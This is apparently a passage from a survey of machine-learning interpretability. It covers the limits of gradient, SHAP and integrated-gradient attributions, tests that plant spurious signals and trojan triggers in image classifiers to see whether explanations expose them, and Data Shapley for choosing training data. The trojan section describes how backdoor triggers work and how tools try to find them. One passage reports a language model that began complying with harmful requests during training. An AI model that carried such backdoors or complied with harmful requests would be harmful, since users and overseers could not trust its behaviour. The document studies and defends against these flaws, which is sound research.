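The plain gradient at *x* = 1 is +1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, so it tells the two models apart. It can do this because it doesn't use a reference, so nothing that happens at −0.8 affects it. Not using a reference also makes it violate completeness and sensitivity (a), which require a method to account for the difference between the input and the reference.

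In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero although the output is 1 higher than at the reference, so the gradient fails the axiom. But zero is the right answer if the user wants to know whether a slight change to *x* would alter the output, while integrated gradients give the right answer if the question is whether *x* is responsible for the rise. In the X-ray case, a gradient map that is dark over the timestamp correctly shows that fading the stamp slightly changes nothing, but it could badly mislead a developer who wants to know what would happen without the stamp.

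The gradient is also guaranteed to give the right direction only for small enough changes, and no fixed size is small enough for every model. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* − 0.001 sin(10,000(*x* − 1)) always stays within 0.001 of the straight line *x*, so raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by about 0.1. But its gradient at 1 is 1 − 10 = −9, which has the wrong sign for this change.

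Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a theorem about this weakness. Gradients carry no usable information about behaviour at other points if the model could be any differentiable function, even one whose slope has a known maximum, but they carry some if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. In that case, if the slope is *s* at the input and can change by at most β per unit of distance, its sign can't change within a distance of |*s*|/β. For *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, that distance is 1/2.

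### Does this happen with trained models?

Nobody trains a network to have the shape of *g*, so the models in the proof might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks, using tables and images. The two tasks were recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision, and detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the X-ray timestamp. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. This is more worrying than the theorem alone, because ordinary training produced these networks.

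American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many choose these with SHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input. To study recourse, Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each rejected applicant. They checked whether changing any one of these alone, by any feasible amount, could get the applicant approved.

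The table shows the logistic regression results as percentages of rejected applicants. The last column comes from a version of SHAP that leaves out features nobody can change, such as age.

| Dataset | One change could get approval | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME lists one | SHAP without fixed features lists one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 29.7 |
| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 34.9 |
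| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 | 66.9 |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists contained no feature that could change the outcome by itself. Most of that figure is explained by the 59% of rejected applicants who had no such feature to list. SHAP's failure is clearer on the German data, where nearly three quarters of the applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP's lists never included such a feature.

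The lists fail because a feature can matter a great deal to a score even when the applicant can't change it, or can't change it enough. Leaving out fixed features helped a lot on the German data but solved only part of the problem. These failures don't come from the theorem, since logistic regression adds up its inputs with fixed weights before turning the total into a probability.

More complicated models did sometimes bend in the way the theorem requires. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rejected one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100 and, if nothing else changed, would have had to earn at least $581 *less* to be approved.

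### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know, then evaluate the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For example, a user who wants to know whether raising a feature would help can raise it in the input and check how the model's output changes.

For recourse, Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of its feasible changes that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

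In every dataset, lists built from responsiveness scores contained only features that worked. This is unsurprising, because the study graded each method by the quantity that these scores compute. The result still illustrates the recommendation that, once a task is defined, it is better to compute the answer than to infer it from something else.

When there are too many possible changes to try, a random sample will do. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, about 18,500 random trials are enough to estimate any such share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. This takes little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large language model, especially as each new question needs new trials. Integrated gradients, by contrast, scores every feature at once with at most a few hundred gradients.

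Even 18,500 random trials can also miss a very small region where the model behaves differently. The guarantee therefore applies to the share of changes that work, not to each individual change.

The bigger limitation of direct queries is that the user must already have a question. The developers of the X-ray network wanted a heat map because they didn't suspect the timestamp. Direct queries can replace attributions for checking a suspicion but are a poor way to come up with one, because an X-ray has too many combinations of pixels to try. Lapuschkin and colleagues used attributions to notice the horse tag, then direct queries to confirm that it mattered.

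### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem covers the worst models in a class, so it doesn't imply that attributions are useless for a typical trained network. If training nearly always produced smooth models, a rule based on SHAP could be right most of the time and still have no guarantee. Experiments are needed to find out how often it is right, and the answer could differ between credit scores and photographs.

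The result also depends on the task. A user who wants to know how far the output is from the reference average can add up the attributions, and completeness guarantees the answer. The theorem concerns questions whose answers depend on how the model behaves near the input, as questions about recourse and reliance on a spurious feature often do.

Linear models escape because they can't bend. If the output is *wx* + *b*, the attribution is *w* times the distance between *x* and the reference average. Suppose *x* = 1, the reference average is 3 and the attribution is −4. Dividing −4 by the distance, −2, gives *w* = 2, so raising *x* raises the output. The user has to do this division, though, because the sign of the attribution is still misleading by itself. (If *x* happens to equal the reference average, the attribution is zero for every *w* and even the division is no help.)

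Günther and colleagues have studied, for tabular data, some of the many model classes between linear models and unrestricted ones. They consider a user who knows which class a model belongs to and its prediction for one input. An explanation given to this user is informative if, for some samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the user previously had to consider possible.

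By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A SHAP value depends on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled point in its own tiny region, give that region any prediction, and leave the SHAP values unchanged. SHAP is uninformative even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, although it then exactly recovers each feature's contribution at the input.

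The result also holds for any finite number of explanations, because each one constrains only a small part of a tree with unlimited parts. This is surprising, since people often hope to understand a model by looking at many SHAP values together.

If the depth is at most *K*, the tree has at most 2^*K* regions, and SHAP becomes informative. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million regions, so the information could be very slight. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient. But their definition is strict in that it only lets the user rule out patterns with certainty. Someone who considers jagged trees unlikely, but not impossible, might still learn something.

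They suspect that a model can have useful explanations at every input only if it is already simple. If so, attributions are most trustworthy on simple models, which are the easiest to understand without them.

### Later attempts at repair

One response is to give the user more information along with the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values become informative when they come with a guarantee of local stability. Completeness helps here because the SHAP values and the average output add up to the prediction, so a limit on how much each value varies nearby also limits how much the prediction varies. If a model has three features whose SHAP values each vary by at most 0.02 in some region, its output varies by at most 0.06 there. But the values can be stable only if the model is, and users don't usually get a guarantee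 of that.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead changes the scores themselves. It proposes a new definition that avoids all the known cases of unsatisfactory SHAP results, and identifies families of classifiers for which the new scores are practical to compute. It also suggests changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known limitations and barely affect performance. However, avoiding the known cases doesn't prove that the new definition has no others. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to any new score that is still complete and linear in their sense.

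Requirements about usefulness can conflict too. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point towards recourse, a change that would get the user a better decision, and also be robust, meaning that its scores change only slightly when the input does. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose *x* is at least 1 or at most −1, and an applicant can change *x* by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can only succeed by going up, and someone at −0.1 only by going down, so the score must be positive for the first person and negative for the second. If the score also changes smoothly with *x*, it must be zero for somebody in between, who could succeed but gets no advice. Fokkema et al. suggest allowing several attributions for one input, so that the person at 0 could receive both a positive and a negative score.

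Another response is to accept that the methods are imperfect. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism" and treats criticisms of imperfect methods mostly as guidance for future research. Günther and colleagues also defend attributions as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, but warn against using them where people need to rely on the conclusions.

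This seems reasonable when someone will check the features that receive credit. A false alarm then takes a few evaluations of the model to detect. A false zero is worse, because a developer who sees no credit on a feature has no reason to check it.

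## Do attribution maps reveal planted flaws in image classifiers?

The impossibility theorem leaves open how well attribution maps work on ordinary trained networks. Since 2018, researchers have studied this by damaging networks on purpose and checking whether the maps show the damage.

### Random weights and random labels

A network's weights hold what it has learned. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers and the map stays the same, the map can't be showing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In one, they randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network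 trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Both methods' maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized.

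With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after many more layers had been randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the reference. In a linear model with a black reference, pixel *i* gets the score *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. If the weights *w*ᵢ are random, a plain gradient map is white noise, but the product is a noisy copy of the photograph. The completeness axiom does not prevent this, since the scores still add up to the correct total, and researchers usually rescale a map before displaying it, which hides the total.

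Convolutional networks also tend to produce outlines because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern is the same across a patch of clear sky but changes at the edge of a wing. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

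Later work made these tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on tasks designed to remove confounding factors, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on randomisation tests but beat several gradient methods when researchers blank out the highest-scoring regions. The checks are best treated as a minimum requirement. They rule out maps that never change under randomisation, which are useless for debugging, but a map that passes may still miss the bug.

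### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on bugs that developers might encounter in practice. They grouped the bugs by whether the contamination was in the training data, the model or the test inputs.

For the first data bug, they placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network gave the matching label to 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. They scored the match by structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look (1 means identical). Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, which is decent evidence that those methods exposed the bug. The other two scored below 0.1.

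A second comparison produced higher scores, from 0.78 to 0.98, but it is weaker evidence. It compared each map with a reference built partly from the same method's map of an empty background, so a method could score well just by being consistent. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored highest at 0.98, but it scored only 0.075 against the ideal map.

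The other bugs were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. The map for a mislabelled training image looked much like the map from a network that had the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99).
- **Reset weights.** Guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the same maps after the upper layers had been reset.
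- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on clothes produced similar-looking maps for a picture of clothing. With integrated gradients the similarity was 0.69, although the two rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) argues that resetting a network's weights is a poor test of an explanation, because the network starts giving wrong answers and anyone monitoring its accuracy would notice. The background bug is a more relevant test, since the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

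The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected the models with mislabelled data, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. With gradient maps, the median rating was 2 for the model with a spurious signal and 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on maps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

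### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In the bird experiment, every image contained the flaw and the researchers knew where to look. A developer has neither advantage. In an example with film reviews, Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data, and the classifier's accuracy on test sentences with that word fell to 47.5%. But fewer than 3.3% of sentences were affected, so someone inspecting explanations at random would probably look at dozens before seeing the problem.

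In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if none of the signals moved more than 10% of the images.

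A user who suspects that a network relies on the tag can look at attribution maps for tagged images. The table shows how closely these maps matched an ideal map that puts all the credit on the tag. For the sound network, a close match is a false alarm.

| Method | Hands, flawed network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, flawed network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
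| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dogs, the sound network's maps matched almost as closely as the flawed network's, and with the gradient they matched more closely. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it, although the first and third columns alone would suggest that the maps work fairly well. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

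A user who doesn't suspect the tag might see only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the flawed and sound networks' maps for untagged images, and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Their figures support this only partly. On the hand images, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak on their scale. So the maps did differ, though some of the difference could be ordinary variation between separately trained networks. A user with only one network wouldn't know what the difference meant.

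The study then gave 200 people a similar rating task and warned only some of them about spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating for a flawed model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Explanations therefore made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. One of the three kinds, which lists influential training images, lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. With a warning, only users of TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model, giving it a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so somebody has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it.

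### Replacing the user with a classifier

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that structural similarity is a bad measure. They invented one explainer that was always right and another that produced pure noise. On the 2022 measure for a known signal, the perfect explainer scored 1.000 and the noise explainer scored 0.965.

Their own measure uses a second classifier in place of the person. For each kind of planted flaw, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks, which differed in their random starting weights. They generated explanations from 70 of each and trained the second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a sound network. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing gives 0.5, so scores for heat maps, influential examples and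 concepts are directly comparable.

Integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on simple pictures of two-dimensional shapes, depending on the flaw, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. The classifier was almost as accurate when the pictures had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class, although people could see nothing unusual in the maps for these pictures.

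The two studies don't really contradict each other. Adebayo and colleagues measured how much maps resemble one another and what people make of them, while Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information a trained map-reading classifier can extract. The explainer had no information about the flaw, but the map-reading classifier had a large advantage. It was trained on maps from 140 networks, each labelled as flawed or sound, and the flawed ones had the same flaw it would later have to detect. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for, so the result is a reason to look for better ways of reading maps, not to trust a developer's reading of one.

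### Twelve trojans

A trojan is a planted flaw in which a particular trigger makes a network give a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, chose trojans because an ordinary test set won't reveal one unless it happens to contain the trigger. They planted 12 in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

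| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| The style of the whole image | An elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using only the patches. They gave each method images that already contained the trigger and measured how well its map correlated with the patch's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two others did modestly better on average, and only occlusion did so consistently. Part of occlusion's lead may come from the scoring, since blanking out blocks of an image produces blocky maps and the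 patches were square. Another method could score lower for highlighting only the part of the patch that the network used.

The harder task was to find the trigger without any image that contained it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods that generate images to make the classifier give a chosen answer, plus two of their own. For the "cicada" trojan, a good method would produce something that looked like a fork. They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Nothing worked for the style trojans. Combining all nine methods did better than any single one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

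*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry then set a new record. The organisers had also hidden four more object trojans in the network, and two of the five entries identified all of them. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helps a great deal but is rarely possible with a real flaw. The style trojans remained unsolved. The paper suggests similar tests for language models, where planted behaviours have since become common.

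### Do the axioms predict the results?

If satisfying axioms made a method better at exposing flaws, integrated gradients should rank near the top. The 2022 column below shows how much more closely each method's maps matched the tag when the network was flawed than when it was sound.

| Method | Axioms | Random weights, 2018 | Flawed minus sound, 2022 (hands; dogs) | Trojan patches, 2023, against an edge detector |
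|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Satisfies all six | Signs change, outline remains | 0.21; 0.02 | No better on average |
| Gradient | Fails completeness and sensitivity (a) | Passes | 0.09; −0.05 | Modestly better on average |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails sensitivity (a) | Fails | 0.20; 0.07 | No better on average |
| Occlusion | Fails completeness | Not tested | Not tested | Consistently better |

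The axioms don't predict the ranking. Integrated gradients had the largest gap on the hands but did worse than the plain gradient on the trojans, where the clear best method was one that fails completeness. Methods with the same justification can also perform differently. Shapley value sampling beat the edge detector on average, while KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, did not.

The tests also disagree with each other. Guided backpropagation failed a test in 2018, but in a 2022 test it separated flawed from sound networks about as well as integrated gradients did. So these results don't provide a better ranking of attribution methods to replace the axioms.

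### Newer benchmarks and tools

Some work sets formal requirements for the benchmarks themselves. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose four: a benchmark should leave the model being explained unchanged, use inputs like the training data, have a right answer to check against, and give a score that changes when the map changes. Their benchmark plants a trigger, then replaces the pixels the map scores highest with those from a clean copy of the image. If the map highlights the trigger, this should undo the trigger's effect. They give their own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4, the highest of those they compare. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests from software engineering, where each small test checks one expected behaviour.

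Clark and colleagues have since added evidence about false alarms. They found that the maps highlighting the watermark most came from networks that had never seen one in training. They also reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but for networks trained with watermarks, integrated gradients now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. If the reference stays at 0, this is the blackbird problem again, with white pixels instead of black.

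Other researchers are trying to make the maps more useful. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines many maps into a table of how much each kind of image region matters, and detects planted shortcuts even when few images contain them. This should help with choosing which images to inspect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several shortcuts in one network and checks whether intervening on the regions it finds changes the network's performance.

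*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) deals with images that don't contain the planted signal. In the study, a network learned to tell sheep from cows on data with a red patch as a shortcut. When the network mistook an unmarked sheep for a cow, Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch because it wasn't in the picture. The paper's method found the training image that had most influenced the mistake, then mapped the pixels responsible in that image, and the red patch stood out. The method needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

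## When do Shapley values pick useful training data?

The sheep-and-cow study found its red patch by looking for an influential training image. Data valuation extends this idea by scoring every training example by its effect on the trained model. Developers can use the scores to decide how much to pay people for their data, find wrong labels, or choose what to train on when they can't use all the data.

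In AI safety, the main use is to find the examples behind a harmful behaviour and remove them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests after a late stage of training. Goodfire identified the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. *Concept Influence* reports that a model trained on the "safest" 5% of a set of conversations was as capable as one trained on all of them, and less harmful.

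Data Shapley is based on Shapley values, which neither project relied on. It has the strongest formal justification of any data valuation method, and researchers have tested it on choosing the examples that train the best model, a task with a clear right answer.

### Data Shapley and its axioms

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat training examples as the players in a cooperative game. The utility function *v*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in *S*, usually its accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. An example's value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the examples could join the training set. This is the same as averaging what example *i* adds to groups of each size, and then averaging over the *n* possible sizes:

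φᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σₖ [average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over all groups *S* of *k* other examples], for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require training a separate model on each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n training examples. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples, and stop adding examples in each order once performance is close to that of the full set.

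They want a fair valuation to satisfy three of Shapley's four axioms: dummy (a useless example gets zero), symmetry (equal contributions get equal values) and linearity. Linearity here means that if performance is a sum of scores on separate test items, an example's value is the sum of its values for those items.

Ghorbani and Zou claimed that Data Shapley is the only method with all three properties, apart from versions that multiply every value by a constant. They also claimed that the properties do not hold for leave-one-out, a simpler method that measures how much performance falls when one example is removed from the full set. Both claims are wrong, because leave-one-out has all three. Data Shapley is unique only with the fourth axiom, efficiency, which here requires the values to sum to the performance of the model trained on all the data. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) states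 the theorem correctly.

The first experiments were encouraging. When Ghorbani and Zou checked training examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, they found wrong labels sooner than with leave-one-out. They also valued patient records from 22 British health centres, and one centre, in Nottingham, got a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but the Nottingham patients who developed the cancer did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't. The model may have learned a pattern from the Nottingham records that didn't hold elsewhere.

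### Three hospitals

Suppose a developer can afford X-rays from two of three hospitals. Hospitals 1 and 2 have equivalent scans of adults, and hospital 3 has scans of children. We can treat each hospital's scans as a single training example. The model is right about a patient if it has trained on scans from that patient's age group, and wrong otherwise. Adults make up 70% of the validation set.

Hospital 1 adds 0.7 to the accuracy if it joins before hospital 2, and nothing if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so hospital 1's value is 0.35. By the same reasoning, hospital 2's value is also 0.35. Hospital 3 always adds 0.3, so its value is 0.3. The values sum to 1, the accuracy with all three hospitals, as efficiency requires.

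A developer who buys the two highest-valued sets gets those from hospitals 1 and 2, which produce a model with 70% accuracy. Either other pair would give 100%. Choosing a pair at random would give 90% on average, so Data Shapley is worse than random choice here.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that the values leave out information the developer needs. If adults make up two thirds of the validation set, all three hospitals have a value of 1/3, and one pair of hospitals is worse than the others. The hospitals would also have a value of 1/3 if each covered a different third of the patients, but then every pair would be equally good. The developer couldn't distinguish the two cases using the values alone.

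### Why the values can be no better than guessing

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. No rule that uses only the Data Shapley values can guarantee a better result than guessing which of two selections would train the better model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about input features, which inspired this one, shows the same limit.

Data Shapley can fail to identify the better selection because it discards most of the information in the utility function. Twenty examples have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, and Data Shapley reduces these figures to 20 values. Many different utility functions therefore produce the same values, and the better selection can differ between them. However, the proof allows any combination of performance figures, even one that no learning algorithm could produce, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

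Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several datasets. For each selection size, they compared the examples with the highest Data Shapley values to 50,000 random selections. On clean data, Data Shapley was only slightly better than the average random selection, or worse, and far below the best one. When they flipped some of the labels, Data Shapley improved as the share of wrong labels grew, until it matched or beat the best random selection. They judged the selections on the same validation set they had used to compute the values. This should have helped Data Shapley, which makes its poor results on clean data more convincing.

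Wrong labels help because they make the comparison between two examples have the same result in every group. Suppose that replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, whatever else is in the training set. Then every term in the average, and so the average itself, is at least as high for the clean example. Wang and colleagues prove that Data Shapley makes an optimal selection under this condition, provided the developer wants exactly as many examples as there are clean ones. Their result doesn't show which clean examples to choose if the developer wants fewer.

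The hospitals don't meet the condition. Hospital 2's scans are more useful than hospital 3's to a developer who has no scans yet (0.7 against 0.3), but less useful to one who already has hospital 1's (0 against 0.3). An average over both situations can't show that the ranking reverses.

Averaging over group sizes adds to the problem. A developer who wants 100 examples out of 1,000 only needs to know what each example adds to the other 99 they pick. Data Shapley gives 90% of its weight to groups of 100 or more other examples, which are too large for that selection. Even among groups of 99, it averages over every possible group, most of which nobody would choose.

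*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the loss according to how sharply returns diminish. The guarantee applies when extra data never hurts and each example adds less as the training set grows. For each example, divide what it adds to all the others by what it adds to an empty set. The curvature *c* is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. Selecting the highest-valued examples then achieves at least (1 − *c*)² of the best possible performance, which is 81% if *c* is 0.1. Hospital 1 adds 0.7 on its own and 0 to the other two, so *c* is 1 and the guarantee falls to 0%.

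### NASH

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, blame two features of the usual procedure. First, a single value doesn't show what an example is good for, so two examples with equal values may help with the same validation items or with different ones. Second, choosing the examples with the highest values maximises the sum of those values, which ignores overlap in what the examples contribute. The selection can therefore be full of duplicates, or of examples from a single class.

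Their method, NASH, splits accuracy into one utility function per validation item, which is 1 if the model gets that item right and 0 if it doesn't. It works as follows:

1. Compute every training example's Shapley value for each validation item separately. This requires no extra training, because anyone computing accuracy already has the individual results.
2. For a possible selection, add up the selected examples' values for each validation item.
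3. Put each of these totals through a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off, such as 1 − *e*^(−λ*x*), and add up the results.
4. Start with nothing, and keep adding whichever example raises this score most.

The levelling off matters because a correct answer can't become more correct. With ten validation images, seven of adults and three of children, and λ = 2, the hospitals come out like this:

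| Selection | Total value, each adult image | Total value, each child image | Plain sum | NASH score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 70% |
| Hospitals 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 100% |

The plain sum equals the Data Shapley value multiplied by ten, so it also scores the wrong pair higher. The two are proportional because the linearity axiom requires the values for separate validation items to add up to the value for overall accuracy. To select better, NASH has to combine the values in a way that violates this axiom.

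Splitting up accuracy helps only if a training example that is good for one validation item is good for it in nearly every group. Tian and colleagues checked this on one dataset and found that, for the worst training example, the contribution had the wrong sign in only 0.16% of cases.

They compared NASH with random selection and Data Shapley on small tables of data and on two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to judge film reviews and pairs of sentences. On data without added errors, Data Shapley sometimes did worse than random selection, while NASH did better than both at every selection size in the main experiments. When they flipped up to 30% of the labels, Data Shapley improved, as Wang and colleagues had found, but NASH still did better.

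These results support the diagnosis fairly well, especially since replacing the curved function with a plain sum removed the advantage. But Tian and colleagues measured success by validation accuracy, which is also used to compute the values, so some of NASH's lead could disappear on new data.

### What dropping an axiom buys

Other researchers kept a single value per example but dropped the efficiency axiom. Kwon and Zou argue that this axiom makes sense for dividing money but hardly matters for ranking data, since doubling every value breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Many methods, called semivalues, satisfy the remaining axioms. Each takes a weighted average of what an example adds to groups of different sizes. Data Shapley weights every size equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest.

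Beta Shapley usually gives more weight to small groups. One more example barely changes a model that already has plenty of data, so random variation can easily hide its effect. In Kwon and Zou's experiments with 200 examples, the effects of correctly and wrongly labelled examples looked alike once the groups had more than about 150 members. Across 15 datasets, a version that strongly favours small groups had an average F1 of 0.458 at finding wrong labels, against 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Data Shapley was slightly better for deciding which examples to remove from a full dataset, where large groups matter more. The best weights therefore depend on the task, but the efficiency requirement fixes the same weights for every task.

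Wang and Jia (2022) raise a different problem in *Data Banzhaf*. Training involves chance, so neural networks trained twice on the same data can perform differently. They valued 20 images five times, changing only the random seed, and the Data Shapley rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.038 (1 means identical). The correlation was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight. Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value can tolerate the largest errors in measured performance of any semivalue before it reverses the order of two examples whose values clearly differ.

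A stable ranking isn't necessarily more useful. When Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often to train on each example, Data Banzhaf gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets. It was best at finding wrong labels on only six, and its average F1 for that task across all 13 was 0.33, slightly below Data Shapley's 0.35.

Neither change solves the hospital problem. The Banzhaf values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the same as the Shapley values. Giving more weight to small groups makes the problem worse, because it moves the values of hospitals 1 and 2 towards 0.7 while hospital 3 stays at 0.3. Leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 0.3, which leads to a good pair, but a developer who discarded all data valued at zero would lose all the adult scans. Wang and colleagues show that their theorem also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

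### Fair pay and useful data

None of this counts against the axioms as rules for paying people. If hospitals 1 and 2 supply equivalent scans, it is fair to pay them equally, and it would be odd to pay one nothing because the other signed first. But a developer who has bought one set has no use for the other. The axioms cover how to share credit for a model trained on all the data, not how to choose the best subset of a given size. It was a mistake to assume that a method suited to sharing credit would also select the best data.

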